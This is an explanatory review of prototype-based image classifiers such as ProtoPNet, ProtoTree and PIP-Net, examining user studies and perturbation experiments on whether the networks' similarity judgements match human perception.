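# Do people understand visual prototypes as the model does? Explaining ProtoPNet and related image classifiers

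## How a prototype network classifies an image

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing parts of it with stored examples, known as prototypes. It shows the user these examples as the reasons for its answer. If a bird's wing looks like the wing in a training photograph, for example, the bird probably belongs to the species in that photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known network of this kind, the Prototypical Part Network, or ProtoPNet, and likened its method to that of a radiologist who compares a suspected tumour on a scan with typical images of tumours. Many later classifiers build on this design, and a survey of the field, *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), began with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet.

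Researchers test most of these networks on photographs of birds. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 60 per species, and its standard split puts 5,994 in the training set and 5,794 in the test set. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, supplied each photograph with a box around the bird, the positions of body parts and many yes-or-no descriptive labels. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the species names and used the boxes only to crop the photographs. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large general collection on which most image networks are first trained. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of its test photographs, so accuracy figures on CUB could be slightly too high.

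### From photograph to species

One worked example in *This Looks Like That* is a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The photograph is cropped and resized to 224 by 224 pixels, then fed into the backbone, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, with two small layers added on top. The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1, which encodes what the backbone has extracted from that region. By position, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, called a patch in the literature. The vectors lie in a space called the latent space.

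A prototype is one more vector of the same length, learned in training and tied to one species. The network subtracts the prototype from the vector in a cell, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives the squared Euclidean distance d. It does this for all 49 cells and turns every distance into a similarity score:

g = log((d + 1) / (d + e))

The constant e is a very small positive number that prevents division by zero. With e = 0.0001, a perfect match (d = 0) scores 9.21. The score drops to 2.40 at d = 0.1, 0.69 at d = 1, and 0.10 at d = 10. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so the score depends mostly on whether a patch is extremely close to the prototype. The maximum score depends on e. With e = 0.00001, a perfect match would score 11.51, but the score at d = 1 would still be 0.69. A similarity score is therefore not a percentage of likeness, and a score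 of 4 does not mean that a patch is twice as similar to the prototype as one that scores 2.

The 49 scores form a similarity map, and the network keeps only the highest, regardless of where it occurs in the image. For the sparrow, a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 at its best cell, while a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If e is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

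CUB models have ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, so the photograph is now represented by 2,000 scores. For each species, the last layer multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. A softmax function then converts the 200 totals into probabilities. A species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1, and training drives the weights on other species' prototypes towards zero, so a species' total is mostly the sum of its own ten scores. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392 against the prototypes of the correct species. At a weight of 1, these two parts alone add 10.9 points to the total. One or two very close matches can decide the classification, because a rival species whose ten prototypes all lay at a squared distance of 1 from the nearest patch would total only 6.9.

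Using prototypes lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. On cropped bird images, Chen and colleagues measured accuracies of 76.1 to 80.2 per cent, depending on the backbone, compared with 74.6 to 82.3 per cent for the same backbones with an ordinary last layer. The largest loss was 3.5 points, and the prototypes improved accuracy with the two VGG backbones. Adding up the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but left three times as many prototypes to look at.

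### Training and projection

Training has three stages, which can repeat in a cycle. In the first, gradient descent adjusts both the backbone and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other. Besides the usual penalty for wrong classifications, the training objective has two distance terms. The cluster cost is, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own species. Lowering this term moves at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right species. The separation cost moves the image's patches away from the nearest prototype of any other species.

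These terms use species labels and distances, and none of them measures whether two patches look alike. Training can therefore place two patches that look quite different close together in latent space if both help to distinguish a species.

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in latent space with no picture attached. In the second stage, projection, the training program searches every patch of every training image of the same species and replaces the prototype with the nearest patch's vector. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 patches in each, it chooses from about 1,470 patches. The prototype is now identical to that patch's vector, so the network can show the patch whenever it uses the prototype. To draw it, Chen and colleagues compute the similarity map for the source photograph, enlarge the map to the size of the image and cut out the smallest rectangle that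 contains the top 5 per cent of values. These rectangles can be misplaced, which Elhadri and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

Overwriting the prototypes could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much each species' total can change. The theorem's main assumption is that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. Under the theorem's assumptions, the total for the correct species can fall by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the total for any other species can rise by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. The prediction stays the same if the totals for the two leading species differ by at least twice this limit. For m = 10, the limit is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the guarantee covers only predictions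 with a lead of at least roughly 14 to 16 points, depending on δ.

The third stage freezes everything except the last layer and refits its weights, with a penalty on those that link a prototype to a foreign species. These began at −0.5 and end near zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird counts as one species because it does not resemble another. (Elhadri and colleagues describe the weights as constrained to be positive. The original procedure discourages negative weights but does not forbid them.)

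### ProtoTree and PIP-Net

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the long sum with a decision tree, the ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype, which no longer belongs to a particular species, and the network measures the unsquared distance from it to the nearest patch. The image goes right with probability exp(−distance) and left with the remaining probability, so a distance of 0 sends it entirely to the right and a distance of 0.69 splits it evenly. Each leaf holds a learned distribution over the species, and the prediction is the average of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A tree of height nine starts with 511 prototypes, and removing the branches whose leaves favour no species in particular leaves about 202. At test time the user can follow only the most likely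 path, which gives the same answer as the full average for 99.9 per cent of test images and passes 8.3 prototypes on average. The absence of a feature also counts as evidence. In one example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to the Scarlet Tanager. The tree needs no cluster or separation cost, and a single projection at the end of training is enough because the learned prototypes are already very close to real patches.

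Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues dropped the distance formula in *PIP-Net*. They objected to earlier training methods' assumption that images of one class share their prototypes. If a class consists of pictures with either a sun or a dog in them, a ProtoPNet or a ProtoTree could learn one prototype for both, since nothing in its training keeps them apart. In PIP-Net, each number in a cell's vector stands for one prototype, and a softmax makes the numbers in the cell add up to 1, so that each patch ideally belongs to a single prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value across all cells, between 0 and 1. Before the network learns any classes, it receives two altered versions of each training image that a person would still find similar, and one loss term pushes the same patch in both versions towards the same prototype. The network could satisfy that term by giving every patch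 to one prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images. The network then learns the classes through weights that are mostly zero and never negative. Species share prototypes, and the total for a species is the sum of presence scores times weights. When an image contains none of the known prototypes, all totals stay near zero and the network can abstain.

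The PIP-Net paper compares the designs on CUB:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 202 | 8.3 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 backbone | 82.0 | 731 | 12 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone | 84.3 | 495 | 10 |

The accuracy column does not rank the designs fairly, because their backbones differ. The ProtoPNet figure comes from the smaller ResNet-34, while the ProtoTree's backbone was first trained on photographs of plants and animals, which gives it an advantage in classifying birds. The fall in the number of prototypes is a firmer result, and it matters because users are unlikely to read 2,000 comparisons to check one bird.

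### What "interpretable by design" covers

Advocates of these models contrast them with post-hoc explanations, which are fitted to an ordinary network after it is trained and may not match what it computes. Chen and colleagues argue that the comparisons ProtoPNet shows are the ones it uses to classify the image, and they credit the network with "a transparent reasoning process". Nauta and colleagues claim more for the ProtoTree. They say it shows its entire classification behaviour and is small enough to print out.

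An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on. Simulatability is a person's ability to work out the model's prediction from the input and the explanation. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) attribute both properties to intrinsically interpretable models in general, and they count prototype networks among these models.

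The claim is sound for the last step of the computation. The decision depends only on the prototypes, and the layer that combines them is a weighted sum (or, in the ProtoTree, a short series of branches). A person with the 2,000 similarity scores and the weights can work out the prediction with a calculator, see how much each prototype contributed, and trace an error to the one responsible. In one ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues found a branching point that distinguished a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. An ordinary classifier could have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

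The similarity scores come from the backbone, whose millions of weights determine which patches lie close together and are as opaque as those of any other deep network. A person who has only the photograph and the pictures of the prototypes must estimate the distances by eye. She can simulate the model only as far as her sense of likeness agrees with its distances, which is not guaranteed. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) points out that two images can have similar latent vectors without sharing features that a person would recognise. The ProtoTree's designers conceded that they could not always tell why the model had rated a patch as highly similar to a prototype.

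Projection ensures that the displayed picture is the true source of the prototype's vector, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues call the step crucial to the claim of interpretability. But it does not show which properties of the picture the vector encodes. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a prototype cut from a photograph of a white pelican. The patch includes the white neck, the orange of the beak and the beak's shape, and the network may be responding to any of them.

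## Whether people and the network agree on what looks alike

People recognise objects largely by shape, but experiments published in 2019 suggested that image networks rely on texture instead. This is a reason to expect that people and prototype networks will judge patches by different properties.

### Shape, texture and colour

The 2019 claim rests on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that mostly answers "cat" has a shape bias, and one that mostly answers "elephant" has a texture bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that the shape-bias score is only relative, because it rises when a network gets either better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures. They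 add that people can use both cues, so a preference for one does not imply an inability to use the other.

Their alternative is a test that can be solved only by recognising shape. An image generator makes 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, they have the same colours and local textures. A network scores a point only if it names both objects correctly. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2 per cent of the time.

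Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks this way, and the scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level. Scores depended heavily on training. Of two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information across them, the one trained on ImageNet's category labels solved 23.6 per cent of the pairs. The other, SigLIP, was trained to match images with written descriptions and solved 77.8 per cent, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet itself (76.4 and 75.0 per cent). BagNet, which uses only small regions of the image, scored near chance. Training on pictures with altered textures, a known way to increase shape bias, improved anagram scores little or not at all. Across all the networks, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

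The 2019 claim therefore no longer holds for image networks in general. It may still be true of networks trained on ImageNet labels, which are the usual backbones of prototype models. The anagrams cannot settle this, because they show whether a network can use shape when no other cue is available, not which cue it relies on in an ordinary photograph. To find that out, experimenters would need to suppress shape, texture and colour one at a time and compare the losses in accuracy. The role of colour is the least certain of the three here, because both pictures in an anagram have the same colours, so colour has no effect on the score.

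The anagrams and prototypes also differ in scale, since the anagrams test the arrangement of a whole animal and a prototype stands for a small part of one. But Doshi and colleagues found that shape recognition in one high-scoring transformer depends on exchanges between distant patches. When they restricted each patch to its near neighbours in the middle layers, the anagram score dropped sharply, and when they allowed only the distant exchanges, it hardly changed. They measured the effect on a vector that summarises the whole image. If the vectors of single patches also carry information from distant patches, a cropped picture of one patch would not show everything its vector encodes.

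### The HIVE studies

The evidence on shape and texture makes a mismatch likely, but measuring it requires people to look at prototypes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed a set of tasks for this purpose in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* lists 19 studies with 50 participants each, but only five of these studies used prototypes. The rest tested GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap. On average, participants rated their experience of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts might have responded differently.

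In the agreement task, each participant saw a photograph of a bird, the species the model had predicted, and the pairs of patches and prototypes behind that prediction. They rated the similarity of each pair from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar), then rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. Each participant did this for ten photographs. The model had classified five of them correctly, but participants did not know which.

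In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four species and had to pick the correct one. For ProtoPNet, the four species were the model's top candidates, and each participant judged four photographs, all of which the model had classified correctly. For ProtoTree, participants saw the path through the tree up to the last two branching points. They then decided whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present, and their answers led to one of the four species.

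Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores, the similarity maps and the weights, and replaced the species names with numbers. Participants therefore had to rely on their own sense of likeness. The results were:

| Measure | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoTree (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: predictions correctly judged right or wrong | 60.0 | 53.6 | 50 |
| Agreement: wrong predictions believed to be right | 53.6 | 62.8 | 50 |
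| Distinction: correct species chosen | 54.5 | 33.8 | 25 |

HIVE's best-known finding is that participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This figure averages six agreement studies covering all four methods, including heatmaps. ProtoPNet had the lowest rate of the six and the ProtoTree was in the middle, while the four heatmap studies ranged from 55.2 to 67.2 per cent. Participants could somewhat detect ProtoPNet's errors, with a mean confidence of 3.0 out of 4 for correct predictions and 2.4 for incorrect ones. For the ProtoTree the means were 2.8 and 2.7, so its explanations barely helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

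Before the main ProtoTree task, participants practised on a small decision tree that sorted fruit by colour, number and shape. They answered 86.5 per cent of those questions correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain the ProtoTree result. Participants also seem to have understood ProtoPNet's principle. In the distinction task, they rated the prototypes' similarity to the photograph at 2.9 on average for the species they chose and 2.1 for those they rejected. They chose the bird whose prototypes looked most like the photograph, as the model is supposed to do, but still failed to identify the model's answer almost half the time.

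A score of 54.5 per cent is nevertheless more than twice what guessing would give, so people's judgements of likeness agree somewhat with the network's. It is hard to tell how much of this agreement concerns the patches, because the explanations included the photographs the prototypes came from, and participants could have compared whole birds and ignored the marked regions.

Participants were also willing to give up several points of accuracy for these explanations, even though the explanations often failed to alert them to an error. The ProtoPNet in the study was 79.9 per cent accurate. Participants were asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. Their answers averaged 84.0 and 85.7 per cent for low-risk uses and about 89 per cent for high-risk ones.

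### The correlations and their sample size

Kim and colleagues also compared the human ratings directly with the models' scores. A higher number means greater similarity on both scales, so agreement between people and the network would produce a strong positive correlation. For the ProtoTree, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.06. The model's score therefore accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in the human ratings.

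A narrow range of ProtoTree scores may have lowered this correlation. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from HIVE in which the scores along one path range only from 0.960 to 0.993. If most of the scores that participants rated fell in such a narrow range, the correlation would be close to zero even if people and the network agreed about larger differences. A near-zero correlation in that range would still matter to users, since these are the matches they see, but it would be weak evidence about the rest of the latent space.

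Kim and colleagues compared rankings rather than raw scores because ProtoPNet's scores are not on a common scale across images. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two rankings were unrelated.

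The minus signs appear to indicate agreement between people and the network, though they are easy to misread as showing that people found the network's best matches the least similar. Kim and colleagues infer a gap between human and network judgments from the fact that there is "no significant negative correlation", which makes sense only if agreement would have produced a negative number. It would if they gave the network's best match rank 1, its next best rank 2, and so on, and compared those ranks with human ratings in which 4 is the highest. If that is how they ranked the matches, −0.52 indicates moderate agreement that was not statistically significant.

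The number of data points can be worked out from the p-values. The standard approximation converts ρ into

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of points. With n = 10, the two correlations give t values of −0.73 and −1.72, which correspond to p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, the two that Kim and colleagues report. With 9 or 11 points, the first would be about 0.52 or 0.46. Ten is also the number of prototypes ProtoPNet starts with for each species, so each point is probably the average rating for one position in the network's ranking.

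With only ten data points, the study could reliably detect only a very strong correlation. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, ρ would have to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of strength 0.5 about seven times in ten. The approximate 95 per cent intervals run from −0.76 to 0.45 for the distinction task and from −0.87 to 0.16 for the agreement task, so the data are compatible with close agreement, with no relationship and, at least in the distinction task, with moderate disagreement. Participants probably made thousands of individual ratings, and analysing those could have given much more precise results.

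Kim and colleagues describe the order in which participants saw the pairs as random, but the instructions on the agreement screen state that the pairs run from high similarity to low. If participants did see them in that order, it could have drawn their ratings towards the network's ranking, and might be why the correlation is stronger in the agreement task.

Elhadri and colleagues cite HIVE as evidence of "a clear misalignment in judgment between humans and PPMs" (part-prototype models). The ProtoTree correlation and the poor results on both tasks support that description. ProtoPNet's correlations are too uncertain to count for or against it.

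### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE on several grounds. It tested only two prototype models, on a single dataset. It asked participants to make fine distinctions in their ratings, although they may not share an idea of what "somewhat similar" means. It used species labels to judge the explanations, without evidence that participants knew the differences between 200 kinds of birds. It assumed that each prototype made sense on its own. It also grouped the prototypes by species and hid their scores, which is not how ProtoPNet reaches a decision.

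Their most serious objection concerns the rectangles that mark a patch. A rectangle around the most active area can include much that the network did not respond to. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the similarity map highlights background, but the rectangle also includes part of the subject. A participant who rates such a pair is not comparing the same areas as the network, so her rating may differ from the network's score even if both use the same criteria for likeness.

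The objection about labels especially weakens the 60 per cent figure, because many species in CUB closely resemble each other. When the model mistakes one sparrow for another, the prototypes of the wrong species may look like the bird in the photograph, so a person who finds the explanation convincing has not necessarily misjudged any patch.

Hiding the network's scores is easier to defend, because participants who saw a high score for a pair might have adjusted their own ratings to match, which would have defeated the purpose of the comparison. Showing the scores is appropriate in a test of whether people can follow the model's calculation, and Davoodi and colleagues later used them that way.

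### Results for six prototype models

Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype models on three datasets: photographs of 196 car models, seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals from ImageNet, and CUB. The models were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four later designs. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. SPARROW adds training terms meant to keep prototypes narrow and distinct. TesNet requires the prototypes of a class to point in perpendicular directions in latent space, so that they encode different things. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. As a baseline, they added ACE, which groups image fragments that a trained network represents similarly but does not classify images.

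All the classifiers had the same backbone, ResNet-18, which makes comparing them fairer than comparing published models. The displays outlined the area where the similarity map was above 70 per cent, instead of marking it with a rectangle. Participants again came from Mechanical Turk. They had to answer all seven questions in a qualifying test correctly, and two of every ten questions in the main task were checks with known answers.

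The first experiment tested prototypes on their own. Participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of the subject. In a separate version, they could also answer "both" or "none", which showed what share of prototypes they found acceptable. The second experiment had the same two versions, but each option was a prototype together with the region it had matched in a new image. Davoodi and colleagues chose the prototypes whose matches counted most towards the classification.

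In the third experiment, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for an image and guessed which class the model had chosen. Each prototype had a class number and a relative confidence next to it, with the top prototype set at 100 per cent. The table gives the results of the third experiment and of the "both" and "none" versions of the first two.

| Method | Prototype acceptable on its own (%) | Match judged similar (%) | Model's prediction guessed (%) |
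|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |

Participants judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar for every method, including TesNet, which had the highest rate. This is better evidence of a gap between people and the network than the correlations in HIVE, because it comes from 1,984 comparisons, covers three kinds of subject and does not depend on rectangles.

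The order of the methods is less certain. When participants had to choose between two matches, they preferred TesNet's 71.9 per cent of the time and ProtoPNet's 64.5 per cent, well ahead of the rest. If each method appeared equally often, it took part in about 570 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The difference between ProtoPNet and TesNet is well within that uncertainty. Of the four newer designs meant to improve on ProtoPNet or the ProtoTree, only TesNet produced matches that people liked better than ProtoPNet's.

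The rates may somewhat understate how often participants saw a match. The instructions told them to select the pair whose regions were closer to each other than the other pair's were, and only then offered "both" and "none". Someone who followed the first part literally would have left out a reasonably good match because the other was better. The study also had no control with randomly paired patches, so it is unclear how far 40 per cent exceeds the rate for unrelated pictures of birds, cars or cats.

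Davoodi and colleagues asked participants to judge conceptual similarity, and gave a face paired with a paw as an example of a bad match. Participants would therefore probably have rejected a brown head that the network had matched with a brown wing by colour. The low rates show that the network often pairs regions that people regard as different things, but those regions may still share a visible property such as colour.

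ProtoTree has the widest gap between the first two columns. Participants accepted almost 90 per cent of its prototypes but only 35 per cent of its matches. This gap can occur because projection gives each prototype a real picture but does not align the network's distances with human judgement. Designers who check only whether their prototypes look sensible will miss the problem.

Davoodi and colleagues found one reason for poor matches while preparing their experiments. On the ImageNet animals, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy with seven prototypes, one per class, yet the image regions it matched to these prototypes looked little like them. A classifier can label an image correctly even when the match is poor, as long as the image is closer to the prototype of the right class than to any other. Once the classes are separate, closer matches do little to improve accuracy.

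### Following the calculation without sharing the judgement

Participants guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96 per cent of the time (last column), even though they had rejected about three-fifths of its matches in the similarity experiment. The display gave them a class number and a confidence for every prototype. They could find the answer without looking at the pictures, by seeing which number came up most often and with the highest confidence. Davoodi and colleagues had also kept only images for which the ten prototypes alone led the model to the same decision as its full set.

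The experiment does confirm that people can follow the last step of the model, but ProtoPool was an exception. Its prototypes belong to several classes at once, so the display listed three class numbers for each, and participants correctly guessed the model's prediction less than half the time. The ten most active prototypes were also a poor summary of ProtoPool. With only those ten, it kept 12 per cent of its original decisions on CUB, and with 100 of its 202 prototypes it kept 39 per cent.

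HIVE's distinction task asked participants almost the same question without showing them the scores. For ProtoPNet, the task used only photographs the model had classified correctly, so the correct species was also the model's prediction. Participants chose it 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when Davoodi and colleagues supplied the scores. The two studies used different backbones, images and numbers of options, so the difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of the scores. But its size suggests that people can predict ProtoPNet's output when given its similarity scores, and do much worse when they have to judge similarity themselves.

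Researchers have seldom directly measured whether people and the network agree on what looks alike. Of the 53 papers in Elhadri and colleagues' survey of work from 2019 to 2025, 45 propose methods and only three are analyses. Some later models come with user studies of their own displays, and other researchers have altered images and recorded how the similarity scores change. Altering images can show which property of a patch makes it similar, which neither HIVE nor Davoodi and colleagues asked their participants. In a similarity rating, a person who matches two beaks by shape appears to agree with a network that matches them by colour.

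## Experiments that separate network similarity from visible similarity

Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that the bird looked the same, and recorded how far ProtoPNet's similarity scores moved.

### A condition for interpretability

They start from a condition that they think any interpretable ProtoPNet must meet: the network gives two patches a high similarity score if and only if the patches look similar to a person. A high score for patches that look different to a person would violate this condition, as would a low score for patches that look alike.

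The argument for the condition starts by defining a system as interpretable if it describes its decisions simply enough for a person to understand, in terms that mean something to her. Hoffmann and colleagues add that the description must match the model's actual reasoning. ProtoPNet's description is a pair of pictures, a prototype and the patch it matched. People also explain themselves by pointing at two things and calling them alike, but this works only if the listener finds them alike for the same reasons. If a person's reasons differ from ProtoPNet's, she would have to work out what the pair means from the latent vectors, which no one can interpret.

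Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because it covers every possible pair of patches and a single exception refutes it. Even two people, such as a birdwatcher and a novice, would not judge similarity alike enough to meet it. The second claim also conflicts with the task of telling similar species apart. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prototype for the Chipping Sparrow's wing, which has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of the Field Sparrow. A network that scored both wings equally, as most people would, could not use the wing to separate the two birds.

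The condition is also too weak. The argument requires the person and the network to have the same reasons, but the condition requires only that they reach the same verdict, which they can do even if the person judges by shape and the network by colour. A person does not have to share the network's judgement to follow it, either. If she knows that a prototype responds to colour, she can understand a match that she would not have made herself.

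A more reasonable requirement is that high similarity scores usually go with a visible likeness in the photographs the model will be used on, and that the user can find out which property a match depends on. Although their own condition is stricter, Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototype networks give interpretable decisions in many cases, and they present their results as a call for caution. A few counterexamples are enough to refute the literal condition, but whether the weaker requirement is met depends on how often mismatches occur in ordinary use.

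### The head prototype on the stomach

To test the first claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB and selected test photographs that the networks classified correctly. They then added noise designed for each photograph, changing every colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph. After the noise was added, the prototype best matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received. The picture looked unchanged, and the network still classified the bird correctly.

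The predicted species can stay the same because the location of a match doesn't affect ProtoPNet's answer, even though location is much of what the explanation shows. A head prototype that scores 4 on the stomach adds as much to the species' total as it would if it scored 4 on the head.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of shift on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two backbones. For each photograph, they tried to move the best match of each of the five highest-scoring prototypes to another patch. At least one match moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

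These rates count a move to any other patch as a success, even a neighbouring one, so they are not the share of heads that ended up on stomachs. One success in five attempts was also enough. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of about 41 per cent for each prototype would produce the 93.0 per cent. Attempts on the same photograph probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the rate for each prototype higher.

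The noise is also unlike anything a camera produces, since it was calculated for one photograph and one network. Image networks in general are vulnerable to crafted noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that this result is not very surprising. When they chose noise of the same strength to change the predicted species instead, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. What the experiment adds is that a correct answer can come with an absurd explanation. It does not show how often this happens in photographs that no one has altered. (A later test, the *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), applies crafted changes only outside the region a prototype has matched, and measures how much the match changes.)

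The usual remedy for crafted noise is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain it. This reduced the success rate to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34. With 200 photographs, the standard error of each figure is about three percentage points, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two backbones could be. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for ResNet-34.

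### Compressed photographs

The second experiment tests whether patches that look alike to a person also get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint blocks and ripples. They compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20 per cent quality and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if a dataset drew them from different sources.

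They then took compressed test photographs that the network had classified correctly, noted the highest-scoring prototype, and gave the network the uncompressed versions. In their examples, that prototype's score dropped sharply, although both versions show the same bird in the same pose. Different prototypes now scored highest, so the user would have received a different explanation.

The accuracy figures show how much the networks relied on the compression. In the table, the "matching" test set has the same 100 species compressed as in training. The last two columns show accuracy after Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving every training photograph a 50 per cent chance of compression, regardless of species.

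| Backbone | Normal training, original photographs (%) | Half the species compressed, matching test set (%) | Half the species compressed, original photographs (%) | Random compression, matching test set (%) | Random compression, original photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

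On the matching test set, the networks scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than normally trained ones, probably because the compression indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to.

The overall figures understate how far ResNet-18's accuracy fell on the original photographs of the 100 species that had been shown compressed. Photographs of the other 100 species were never compressed and are identical in both test sets, so the entire drop comes from the first 100. Those species make up about half of the test photographs, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 points. If ResNet-18 had recognised about 80 per cent of them before, it now recognised only about 10 per cent.

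A user looking at the explanations would have seen two birds' heads side by side, both plausible, with nothing to indicate that the score depended on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compression artefacts as almost unrecognisable, though they did not test this on viewers. Someone who looked closely might notice the artefacts at this quality, but would have no reason to think they mattered.

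This failure is closer to ordinary use than the stomach example, because no one designed the compression to mislead a particular network. It is still an extreme case, since every photograph of 100 species was compressed and none of the others were. In most real collections, the link between image quality and class would be weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues are more worried about medical images, where the device or lighting can leave similar traces and people are less able to notice a strange match than with birds.

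Random compression was an easy and fairly effective repair. The gap between the two test sets shrank from 35 points to less than 2 for ResNet-18, and accuracy on the original photographs stayed close to that of normal training. The scores of the top prototypes also became less erratic, but compression still affected them. The evidence on the scores is limited to plots for one photograph per backbone. The repair also requires developers to know in advance which artefact to vary.

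### Random noise and unaltered photographs

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet under more ordinary conditions with two automatic measures, which use the positions of 15 body parts marked in CUB. For each prototype, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around its best match in a photograph and list the body parts inside. One of these measures, the stability score, is the share of test photographs in which this list stays the same after they add random noise. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8 and 60.4 per cent, depending on the backbone.

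Random noise does not target the network's weaknesses, so it is more like the grain in a poor photograph than like crafted noise. But it was much stronger than the noise Hoffmann and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 of the 255 colour steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The measure counts even a small shift as a failure if it leaves the bird's eye just outside the box, so the remaining 40 to 46 per cent cannot all be cases of a prototype jumping to an unrelated part of the bird.

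Other designs can be much more stable. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists a stability score of 89.7 per cent for PIP-Net, and suggests that this may be due to its first stage of training, which uses pairs of altered images. That stage trains the network to do something close to what the stability score measures.

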